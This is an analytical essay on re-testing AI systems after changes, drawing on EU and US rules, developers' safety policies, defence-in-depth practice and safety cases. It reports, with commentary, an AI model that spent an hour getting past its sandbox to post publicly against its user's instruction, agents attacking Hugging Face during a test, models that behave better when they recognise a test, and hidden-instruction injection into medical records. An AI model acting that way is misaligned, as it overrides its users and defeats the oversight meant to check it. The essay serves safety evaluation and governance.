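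Jones and colleagues studied attackers who divide a task between models, but later work has found similar failures where nobody does this. In An and colleagues' study, most of the unsafe answers came from a safe model reading safe documents. A company can at least test that combination, since it owns both the model and the documents. But nobody can test a model with every other model that an attacker might use, so the developer has to rely on monitoring and on controls outside its own product.

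### Internal use

A developer's staff use a model long before the public gets it. They may give it access to real code and company accounts, and tasks that run for days, when the safeguards for the public version may not exist yet. Internal use is therefore a deployment stage of its own. OpenAI has acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

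OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built to work by itself for very long periods after it took unwanted actions while staff were using it. The model had gone through OpenAI's usual tests before deployment, but they hadn't revealed these actions.

The tests had missed the effects of persistence. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, its user had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post. The model spent about an hour getting past the limits of its sandbox and then posted publicly. In other work, each step looked acceptable by itself, and only the whole sequence revealed something nobody would have approved. The model was also worse at remembering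 its instructions during long tasks, which a short test can't reveal.

OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions. It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Then it turned on the new safeguards and replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

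This was a sensible way to retest, but the evidence is thin. The post doesn't give the number of incidents or the share that the monitor caught. A replay also checks for known failures, and the model may not repeat what it did the first time. Above all, the result applied to one kind of internal use, not to the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face that month.

### What carries over, and what retesting costs

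Some results still hold after a change. Kaya's 8-bit copies, which round the weights less, had about the same refusal rates as the originals. In the Bloomberg study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with harmless documents. The eleven models' ranking by safety also stayed mostly the same, so tests without retrieval could have helped a company choose between them.

Bad safety results seem more likely than good ones to hold at the next stage. Many of the questions that drew unsafe answers without retrieved documents also drew them with documents, and retrieval added new failures. A company can therefore reject a model that does badly in a simple chat test before building the whole product.

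Limits in ordinary code still hold at the next stage as long as nobody changes the code or finds a way round it. The bank's £500 limit works the same whichever model requests the payment. Test results on what a model knows should also hold after most changes to the system around it. Giving the model access to a calendar, for example, doesn't add to its knowledge of virology. Web search is an exception, since it could supply facts that the developer had filtered out of the training data.

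A company can't retest every configuration. If each of the six elements of a configuration has just two versions, there are 64 configurations. The size of each test depends on how small a change the company wants to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, a company needs only about 90 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like Llama-3-8B's, from 0.3% to 9.2%. It needs about 2,300 for each version to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Large losses of safety can be detected with few questions, which is encouraging because several of the studies above found large ones.

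Repeating a test may also give the company only more false reassurance if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. AI Brief (2026), a news digest, reports that OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by simulating deployment. The company analysed about 1.3 million anonymised conversations, and its predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The digest adds that models were less likely to recognise these simulations as tests, but both this claim and the error figure come from OpenAI.

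### How much to test after a change

A company can decide whether a test is worth running with a rough calculation. Let p be the chance that the change has introduced a serious fault, d the chance that the test would find it, and L the cost of the harm it would do before monitoring caught it. Leaving aside anything the law requires, the test is worthwhile if

p × d × L > the cost of the test

If p is 10%, d is 80% and L is £500,000, the company should be willing to spend up to £40,000. Good monitoring lowers L when a harm is visible and reversible, such as a wrongly booked appointment, but it helps much less with a leaked diagnosis.

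Fine-tuning has a high p and can cause damage in unrelated subjects, so the company has to test widely. Giving a model its first tool that can take actions raises both p and L. The effects of compression or new documents are easier to check for, because a tester can send the same requests to the old and new versions and compare the answers. The sorting below is based on these differences and is a judgement from the evidence, not an established standard.

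| Change | Response | What to test or watch |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or any fine-tuning | Full re-evaluation | Refusals, behaviour in unrelated subjects, and actions if the system has tools |
| A first tool that can act, or much longer unsupervised tasks | Full re-evaluation of behaviour | Attempted and completed actions, over tasks as long as the real ones |
| Opening an internal system to the public | Full re-evaluation of the safeguards | Adaptive tests, because attackers can now choose the inputs |
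| Loosening a safeguard | Targeted check, or a full one if earlier results depended on it | The harms that the safeguard was there to prevent |
| A new kind of document | Targeted check | Harmful and private requests, with the documents in place |
| A compressed copy | Targeted check | The same requests to the copy and the original |
| Rewritten instructions | Targeted check | Refusals and use of tools |
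| More documents or users of a kind already tested, or a tighter limit in code | Monitoring | Complaints, blocked actions and unusual patterns |

A targeted check should lead to a full one if the results change by more than a margin the company set beforehand. Kaya used 5 percentage points, which suits a comparison of refusal rates but would be far too large for a harm such as sending records to strangers. Kaya also tested an 8-bit copy as a control, and between 3% and 10% of individual verdicts changed even though the overall rate did not. Testers who treat every changed answer as a problem will therefore waste a lot of time.

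All of this depends on knowing what has changed. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends in its guidance on securing AI systems that companies document and review every change to training data, code and configuration. The main purpose is to catch tampering, but testers could use the same record to see which of their results are out of date. Small changes can also add up to a large one, so the company should compare the system with the last version it tested fully, as well as with the previous version.

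### A hospital adds records and bookings

Suppose a hospital has a chat assistant that tells patients the visiting hours and how to prepare for a scan. The developer has tested the model, and the hospital has tested the assistant. The hospital now wants the assistant to look up patients' records and to book, move and cancel appointments.

Neither the records nor the booking tool changes the model's weights, so the developer needn't repeat its tests of dangerous knowledge. The records are a new kind of document, and adding them alone would call for only a targeted check. But the booking tool lets the assistant act for the first time, so the hospital needs to fully evaluate how the assistant behaves with both additions switched on.

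Testing the record search and the booking tool separately could miss the worst problems. The search might correctly show a patient only her own file, and the booking tool might correctly send a confirmation for every appointment. Together, they could put her diagnosis in the "reason for visit" line of a text message to a phone she shares with her family. Records also contain letters from outside the hospital, so a hidden instruction in one could now cancel an appointment, whereas before the booking tool was added it could at worst have produced a bad answer.

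The testers should use invented patients, and the test cases should include two patients with the same name, a man asking about his former wife, and a letter with a hidden instruction. They should count the actions the assistant attempts as well as those that go through. Bookings may be harder than they look. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that most of the 12 health agents it tested scored lowest on managing patients' profiles, which is also a purely administrative task.

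*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes a booking assistant with eight tools and several layers of fixed rules. The assistant completed 91.8% of its tasks and behaved safely in 96.0% of the safety-critical tests. At that rate, a hospital that received 50 requests a day like the ones in those tests could expect about two safety failures a day.

The hospital should therefore put the most important limits in code. The code can restrict the record search to the logged-in patient, whatever input the model sends, and leave the reason for the visit out of the confirmation. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes supervised agents that may prepare orders and messages but can't place or send them until a clinician has reviewed them. It also calls for a record of the data the agent used, the tools it called and the person who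 approved the result. For routine scheduling, the hospital could require a receptionist's approval only for cancellations, since a patient can easily correct a wrong booking but may wait weeks to replace a lost cancer appointment.

After a trial in one clinic, the hospital can add similar clinics and rely on monitoring. If it later fine-tunes the model on its own consultations, it should repeat the full evaluation, because the clinical assistant in *SafeTune* lost a third of its refusals that way. The company hosting the model may compress it without telling the hospital, so the hospital's contract should require notice. The hospital could also put the same 90 or so harmful questions to the assistant every month, which would usually reveal a large drop in safety.

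## When do laws and company policies require a new evaluation?

Whether a hospital has to retest its AI assistant after adding a booking tool depends on what changed and which rules apply. Many rules call for a new evaluation after a "substantial" or "significant" change, and often let the company that made the change decide whether it qualifies.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest product rules for *high-risk* systems, including those used in hiring, education, lending and policing. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The *deployer* uses it at work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with its latest changes. Under Article 9, the provider has to keep identifying and reducing risks throughout the system's life. Before selling the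 system, the provider also has to test it against metrics and thresholds it has already set.

Under Article 9, the provider first removes or reduces each risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for whatever it can't eliminate, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable after all these measures, both for each hazard and overall, so safeguards at higher layers count toward that judgment. But a provider that can feasibly repair a fault isn't supposed to just warn people about it in the manual.

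This order doesn't run strictly from lower layers to higher ones, because Article 9 refers to the design of the system, not of the model. A payment limit that a provider builds into its software could therefore plausibly count as design, even if the model is still just as easy to fool.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This applies even if the same customer keeps using the changed system. For hiring and most other stand-alone uses, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body.

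These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Under the Act's transitional rules, most systems already on the market by the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, which could mean leaving a known weakness unfixed.

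### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours on X-rays, and it expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan would have three parts:

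1. A description of the changes, such as retraining the software on images from two new scanners.
2. A protocol for making and testing them. The company might promise to use 1,000 images kept out of training, and to release the update only if the software finds at least 92% of the tumours on each type of scanner.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including the risk that training on new scanners makes the software worse on old ones.

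The company can use the plan to release an update only if the update passes. If the company also wants the software to detect broken ribs, it will generally need a new application.

In its guidance, the FDA also asks about the combined effect of all the planned changes. Small losses can add up even if each update passes its own test. If each update is allowed to miss one percentage point more tumours than the version before it, the tenth could miss ten points more than the original.

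The AI Act has a looser version of the same idea. Changes that the provider planned in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, and Article 43 confirms this for systems that keep learning after sale. But the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, while the provider of a hiring system approves its own plan.

Such plans suit products with a narrow purpose and a measurable result. The X-ray company can define a missed tumour before it makes any changes. The developer of a general chatbot would struggle to list next year's changes, let alone the test each must pass.

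### General-purpose models

The AI Act regulates *general-purpose* models, such as the one the bank rents, separately from the products built on them. The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

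Under the Code, the developer runs light tests throughout the model's life, at points it defines in advance, for example by training compute or by who has access. It does a full risk assessment before release and has to reassess if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been seriously undermined. That could happen because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do, because people are using it differently, or because of a serious incident. The developer needn't repeat the parts of the earlier assessment that still hold. For its most capable models, it also sends the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

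The developer judges risk with filters, vetted access and other safeguards around the model in place. Loosening a filter can therefore require a new assessment, even when the weights stay the same, if the developer relied on that filter to justify release.

The Code goes easier on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

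- The developer can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the old model on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities.
- No known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards is likely to raise the risk.

The developer can then do without outside evaluators for that risk. This is sensible for a smaller version of a tested model, but capability benchmarks can miss a loss of safety, such as the one Kaya found in a compressed copy of Qwen. The last condition helps little if the developer runs few tests, because it will then know of few differences.

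A developer also has to decide who makes these judgements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on one of the Code's commitments, lists four responsibilities to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

A company that modifies someone else's model may itself become the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold identifies companies that have practically trained a new model. It is a poor guide to whether a modified model is still safe, since Betley and colleagues damaged GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on only 6,000 coding examples.

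### California, New York and NIST

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow their own safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

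California's law doesn't define the "substantial modification" that requires a new report. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to qualify. The developer also chooses the tests and can take its safeguards into account, because the framework has to cover whether they are adequate. California can fine a company for breaking its commitments, which gives the state less power over companies that make few of them.

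SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, a stage that the AI Act's high-risk rules mostly leave out. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions.

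New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since its amendment in early 2026, it largely follows California's law, including the duty to publish a report on new and substantially modified models. Neither law requires anything of a bank or hospital that only uses such a model.

Voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is closer to the evidence on what makes models less safe. In its 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST advises companies to reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning it or connecting it to a document search. Because the profile names these changes, companies don't have to argue over whether they are "substantial". Companies should also reassess the risks before using another company's model for a purpose that the original tests didn't cover. The company making the change is responsible for the reassessment, and under NIST's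 wider framework it should also document the remaining risks to buyers and users.

### Company policies

Three leading developers have their own rules for catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind's rules refer to a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Policy | When the company does a new analysis | What it repeats | If conditions or safeguards change after release |
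|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 2026 | Every three to six months, and sooner for some models that are much more capable or pose much greater risks | A Risk Report, or a separate analysis of one model | Reports noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025 | For any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards review doesn't cover | Tests of dangerous abilities, the review of safeguards, or both | Does a new review if a significant change, such as publishing the weights, makes the old one inapplicable |
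| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3, September 2025 | At the first outside release of a new frontier model, and for later versions with meaningful new abilities or much better performance | The risk assessment, plus a safety case if the model reaches a danger threshold | Can update the safeguards and the safety case |

All three companies take their safeguards into account when they assess risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, commits the company to analysing the risk that remains after its mitigations for each type of threat.

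OpenAI's trigger fits the evidence best because it covers changes to the system around the model as well as to the model itself. Anthropic instead issues its Risk Reports on a regular schedule. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. For models used only by its staff, it has 30 days to do this after determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or from automating research. Staff may already be using the model by then.

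Reporting on everything in use on a fixed schedule should catch small changes that add up. But Anthropic released at least four models between June and September 2026, so a single report may have to cover several of them. The company still publishes a system card with each model.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The policy also required tests every three months. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That reason is fair, but the change also shows how easily a company can change its own rule.

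Laws and company policies are weakest on changes to safeguards. Anthropic's policy did not require a new public analysis before the company loosened Fable 5's biology filter. Anthropic had promised only to report noteworthy changes and to make a "strong attempt" to keep lasting ones from significantly raising the risk. It did check the new filter, but if the old filter was part of the argument for releasing Fable in June, Anthropic needed to revisit that argument in August, before users got the new one.

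Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. OpenAI's pause of its long-running model in July showed that internal use deserves firm rules. None of the triggers in the table clearly covers a test run with the usual safeguards switched off, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test.

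### A firm that screens job applicants

Suppose it is 2028 and the postponed rules apply. A small software firm in Lyon fine-tunes a general model on 40,000 old job applications and sells it to employers as a tool for ranking candidates.

The firm is the provider of a high-risk hiring system, but it hasn't become the provider of a general-purpose model. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a third of that is 5 trillion. At about 1,250 tokens per application, the firm used about 50 million, which is 100,000 times less. The developer therefore remains responsible for the model.

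The firm has to do the assessment even if a recruiter always makes the final decision. The recruiter is a safeguard that may reduce the risk, but under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains. The guidelines also treat linked systems as a whole, so the firm can't avoid the assessment by splitting the tool into one program that extracts qualifications and another that scores them.

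Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A personnel department that sets up an ordinary chatbot to sift CVs might take on all the duties of the Lyon firm without realising it, even though it wrote no software.

Those duties require the firm to manage risks, examine its data for bias, test the tool, write technical documentation, declare that the tool complies and register it in an EU database. Official standards would help the firm comply, but in May 2026 most were still being prepared.

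The Act also requires the Lyon firm and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs. If the firm had started from a finished chatbot instead of a bare model, the chatbot's provider would have to explain its known limitations and ways of failing, and give access for testing. But a provider can avoid that duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, which would leave the firm with the same obligations and far less help.

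Even a cooperative developer may not have run the tests the firm needs. The Code of Practice concentrates on weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Good results in all four areas do not show whether the fine-tuned tool gives lower scores to women who took a year off to have a child.

Employers have lighter duties. They must follow the firm's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and staff about it. If they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and alert the firm and the authorities. The firm has to monitor the tool too, so both may investigate the same complaint, or each may wait for the other to act.

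Later changes can move the duties from one company to another:

| Change | Who has to act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| The firm updates the tool within limits that it set in its first assessment | The firm | No new assessment, but continued risk management |
| The developer replaces the model that the firm rents | The firm | A new assessment, if the firm hadn't planned for the change and it affects compliance |
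| An employer fine-tunes the tool on its own past hires, and this affects compliance | The employer, which becomes the provider | A new assessment |
| An employer uses the tool to choose people for redundancy | The employer, which becomes the provider | A new assessment, because the purpose has changed |
| An employer puts its own name on the tool | The employer, unless a contract allocates the duties otherwise | All the duties of a provider |

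The second change is the easiest to miss, since the developer may not announce it.

### What the employer can't test

Suppose one of the customers is a town council. As a public body, it has to assess the tool's effects on people's rights before first using it, including the specific risks to each affected group. A private company doesn't have to do this when it uses the same tool to fill the same kind of job, although data protection law may require a similar assessment. The council can rely on an existing assessment by the firm that sells the tool in similar cases, and it has to update its own when the facts change.

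The council can't inspect the weights or the training data. It relies on the firm's instructions, and the firm relies partly on the developer's documents. The firm must state the tool's accuracy but must give results for particular groups only "when appropriate".

The council could measure the results itself, but it would probably have too few applicants. Detecting a gap in approval rates as small as the lender's would take about 2,100 equally qualified people from each group. If the council gets 200 a year from each group, that would take more than ten years. The firm could reach that number in about five months by pooling results from 25 customers like the council, but the customers control much of the data and may not have recorded applicants' groups.

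The council can test for bias without internal access to the system or many real applicants. It can submit the same invented CV twice, under different names or with and without a year's gap, and compare the rankings. A few hundred pairs could reveal a large bias linked to a detail the testers varied, but not one linked to a detail that stayed the same, such as a postcode or a hobby.

So the council should get the rest by contract before it buys. It should ask for test results by group, permission to run its own tests, notice before anyone changes the underlying model, and a yearly analysis of pooled results from all customers. A large city might get these terms, but a small town probably won't. If the firm refuses, the council can limit the harm by having a person read the applications that the tool ranks lowest.

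## By what test can one control be accepted in place of another?

No rule sets how carefully the council's staff must read the low-ranked applications before the council can consider its hiring tool's possible bias addressed. Engineers in several older fields have written rules for when one control can replace another, and the rules for reactors, machines, chemical plants and payment cards are specific enough to compare.

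### Four older sets of rules

The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, divides the protection of a nuclear power station into five levels, from preventing faults to protecting the public after a release of radiation. *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) gives a method for checking all five. In an earlier edition, the IAEA wrote that failures at one level, or even at several, shouldn't endanger the next. In its design requirements, the IAEA calls for levels that are as independent as practicable, and it doesn't accept the presence of the other levels as a reason to run a reactor at power with one missing. An operator therefore can't excuse a leaky containment building by arguing that the fuel is very unlikely to melt.

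The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows more trading of one control for another. Under its *Regulatory Guide 1.174, Revision 3* (2018), an operator who wants to change a plant's licence can support the request with a risk calculation. The NRC treats an increase of less than one in a million per year in the chance of damaging the reactor core as very small, and it normally won't consider an increase of more than one in 100,000. However small the increase in risk, the change also has to leave a reasonable balance among the layers and preserve the defences against common-cause failures. The operator also can't make up for weaker equipment by relying too heavily on "programmatic activities", which are things people have to remember to do, such as inspections.

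At the Indian Point nuclear plant near New York, fire rules required insulation that would protect the cables that control a shutdown for an hour, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted insulation that lasts 24 minutes. A district judge upheld the decision because the agency had reviewed the change thoroughly, but an appeals court objected to the lack of public participation.

Nuclear engineers still argue about how firm these conditions should be. In the NRC's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, advisers complained in 1999 that people were using "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" to oppose changes that risk calculations supported. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an internal NRC group that studied the Fukushima accident decided that defence in depth is a philosophy and can't have a rigid definition. In 2016 the commissioners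 told the agency not to develop formal criteria for how much defence in depth is adequate. The industry cited this decision in comments to the NRC objecting to parts of the new guide.

Under ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, the maker of a metal press first designs out whatever hazards it can, then fits guards, and only then warns users about what remains. The maker can't use a warning label in place of a guard it could have fitted. It assesses the risk again after each step, in case that step has created a new hazard. It also has to consider whether workers will have a reason to defeat a guard, since people tend to prop open guards that slow them down.

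Chemical companies use *layer of protection analysis*, in which engineers estimate how often something starts an accident, then multiply by the chance that each *independent protection layer* fails. A layer counts only if it can stop that particular accident by itself, doesn't depend on whatever started the accident or on any other counted layer, and can be tested. It should also fail no more than one time in ten.

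Suppose a faulty control system would overfill a tank once in ten years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails one time in 100, so the tank should overflow once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm uses the same level sensor as the control system, a broken sensor can both cause the overfilling and keep the alarm from sounding. Engineers then leave the alarm out of the calculation, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years.

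Testing matters because a separate layer may not be working, and nobody may know. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling. The independent switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work either, because staff hadn't understood that it needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The petrol overflowed and exploded.

The payment-card industry has the most explicit rules on substitution. Its security standard, PCI DSS, lets a shop use a *compensating control* when it can't meet a requirement for a documented technical or business reason. The control must serve the original requirement's purpose, give about the same protection, address any extra risk from not meeting the requirement, and go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements. Suppose an old server can't give each member of staff a separate login. The shop can't offer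 its firewall as compensation, because the standard already requires one. It could have staff connect through another machine that identifies each of them and records what they do. The shop must justify the arrangement in writing, and an assessor reviews it every year.

| Rule | When a substitute is acceptable | How good it has to be | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA design requirements | Never for a whole missing level while the reactor is at power | Not applicable | The national regulator |
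| NRC guide | When the added risk is small and the layers stay balanced | It can be slightly worse than the original | The NRC |
| ISO 12100 | When the maker can't practicably design the hazard out | Good enough to reduce the remaining risk adequately | The manufacturer |
| Layer of protection analysis | Whenever the layer meets the criteria | Good enough to reach a target frequency | The plant's owner |
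| PCI DSS | When a documented constraint rules out the original | About as good as the original | An assessor, often from outside |

All of these rules require a substitute to act on the same harm as the control it replaces. The nuclear and chemical rules also require it to keep working when something else has failed. The rules differ mainly on what to compare the substitute with. If the original control stops 99.9% of accidents and the company's target needs only 99%, a chemical engineer can accept a substitute that stops 99%, but a card assessor shouldn't.

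### Which conditions carry over to AI

The rule against counting a control twice applies directly to AI systems. The bank that let its model refuse fewer requests because the application checked customers' records would fail the card industry's test, since that check was already in place.

The chemical industry's test of independence also works for AI systems, and engineers can often apply it by looking at a diagram. OpenAI's package service would have failed the test because two barriers relied on the same service. The test is harder to apply to two language models because they may share weaknesses that don't appear in a diagram.

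ISO 12100's order is harder to apply to AI models. Removing a hazard from a press rarely makes the press useless, but removing knowledge of hacking from a model also removes its ability to help defenders. A developer can nearly always claim that designing the hazard out isn't practicable, so the order would do little to constrain developers unless someone else judged that claim.

Failure rates are the part of these tests that carries over least well to AI systems. Nobody's intent changes a valve's chance of sticking, but attackers study a filter and look for requests it misses. Of the four industries' rules, only the card standard deals mainly with intelligent attackers. Its test for a substitute is based on purpose, comparison with the original and a yearly check, and requires no failure rate.

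Even without attackers, tests can't establish very low failure rates in practice. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter fails less than once in a million requests would require testing it on about three million random requests without a single failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that high confidence also requires engineers to understand how a system works internally, which they consider infeasible for AI at present. They prefer to surround the AI with simpler systems that engineers understand, and to make a safety argument that relies little or not at all on the AI itself.

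The bank's payment limit is that kind of guard. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards can't be so simple, because a device that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to recognise vehicles first. A filter for questions about weapons can't be that simple either, because fixed code can't distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. A developer that relies on such a filter has to place some trust in an AI system, and needs evidence for how much trust is justified.

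### How to build the argument

A safety case sets out the evidence that a system is safe and the reasoning from that evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK defence standard, which requires the case to show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". In the simplest kind of case, the developer argues that the model cannot cause the harm. Once tests show that it can, the developer has to argue from the safeguards instead.

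The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards have to prevent, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and then argues that all of this is adequate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people at the same institute, applies the steps to an imaginary developer.

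**Naming the harm.** The developer claims only that its assistant adds no more than a set amount of risk through one route to large-scale harm. The claim covers attempts lasting more than two weeks by people with little experience and less than $30,000. It leaves out expert groups and governments, which would need a separate argument.

**The unprotected model.** The developer then estimates how much harm people would do without the assistant, and how much they would do with a version that answers everything. In both cases the calculation is

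risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The assistant raises p(t), and safeguards lower it again by making people spend time getting round them. If someone has a 10% chance of success after 60 days with the unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes 90 days, he needs 150 days for the same chance, and many people would give up before then.

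A hired team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. The team tests refusals, filters and repairs together, so the result reflects any weakness these safeguards share. Banning testers would leave them less time to look for weaknesses, so the developer lets them continue, tells them whenever the system would have banned them, and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

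This design measures how often bans occur during realistic attacks, which a separate test of the ban system could not do. Testing layers separately is still useful. If the complete system stops 98% of attacks and the output filter alone also stops 98%, the other layers add almost nothing, and users' requests would go nearly unchecked if the filter crashed. The overall result would not show this. But testing the layers only separately would miss combined attacks like those of McKenzie and colleagues.

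Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be more skilled than the people they stand in for, to receive large payments for success, and to own no shares in the developer. Except as part of its normal repairs, the developer shouldn't train its filters on the testers' requests, because that would tailor the filters to the test.

Testing continues after release, and acceptance can be withdrawn. If the developer forecasts that the risk will pass its limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict the assistant. Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month was enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to reach the limit, because an attempt to cause harm takes a long time even with the assistant's full help. They stress that the month is arbitrary and would be too long for a harm someone could do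 in days. US reactor licences set similar deadlines. A plant with one of its two emergency cooling systems out of order can typically run for 72 hours before it has to start shutting down.

The weakest part of the example is the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. It rests on the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. But the developer can weaken them itself, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's filters. The case should therefore name the safeguards it depends on and expire when anyone weakens one.

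### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most writing on safety cases concerns release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and it doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

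OpenAI's proposal covers three kinds of safeguard: training that doesn't reward cheating, containment, and monitoring. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use their own models to attack the sandboxes, keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and block a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. The proposal doesn't cover internal or public use of the models.

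*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a process in which several senior people would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

The automatic pause improves on OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August. That rule was a programmatic activity in the NRC's sense because it worked only if staff were paying attention. By November, OpenAI had also built a control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the shared computing system, so each research team doesn't have to build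 its own.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. The company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, because it is less certain of the model's behaviour at that stage. Once the model has wider access, it relies more on the model's training and on system-level controls. In each review, the company therefore has to decide whether one set of layers can make up for weakness in another.

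On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* extended the idea to the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of ability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main criterion would be how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI left open how to enforce the thresholds. It favours measuring ability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

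### Invented numbers, interested authors and old tests

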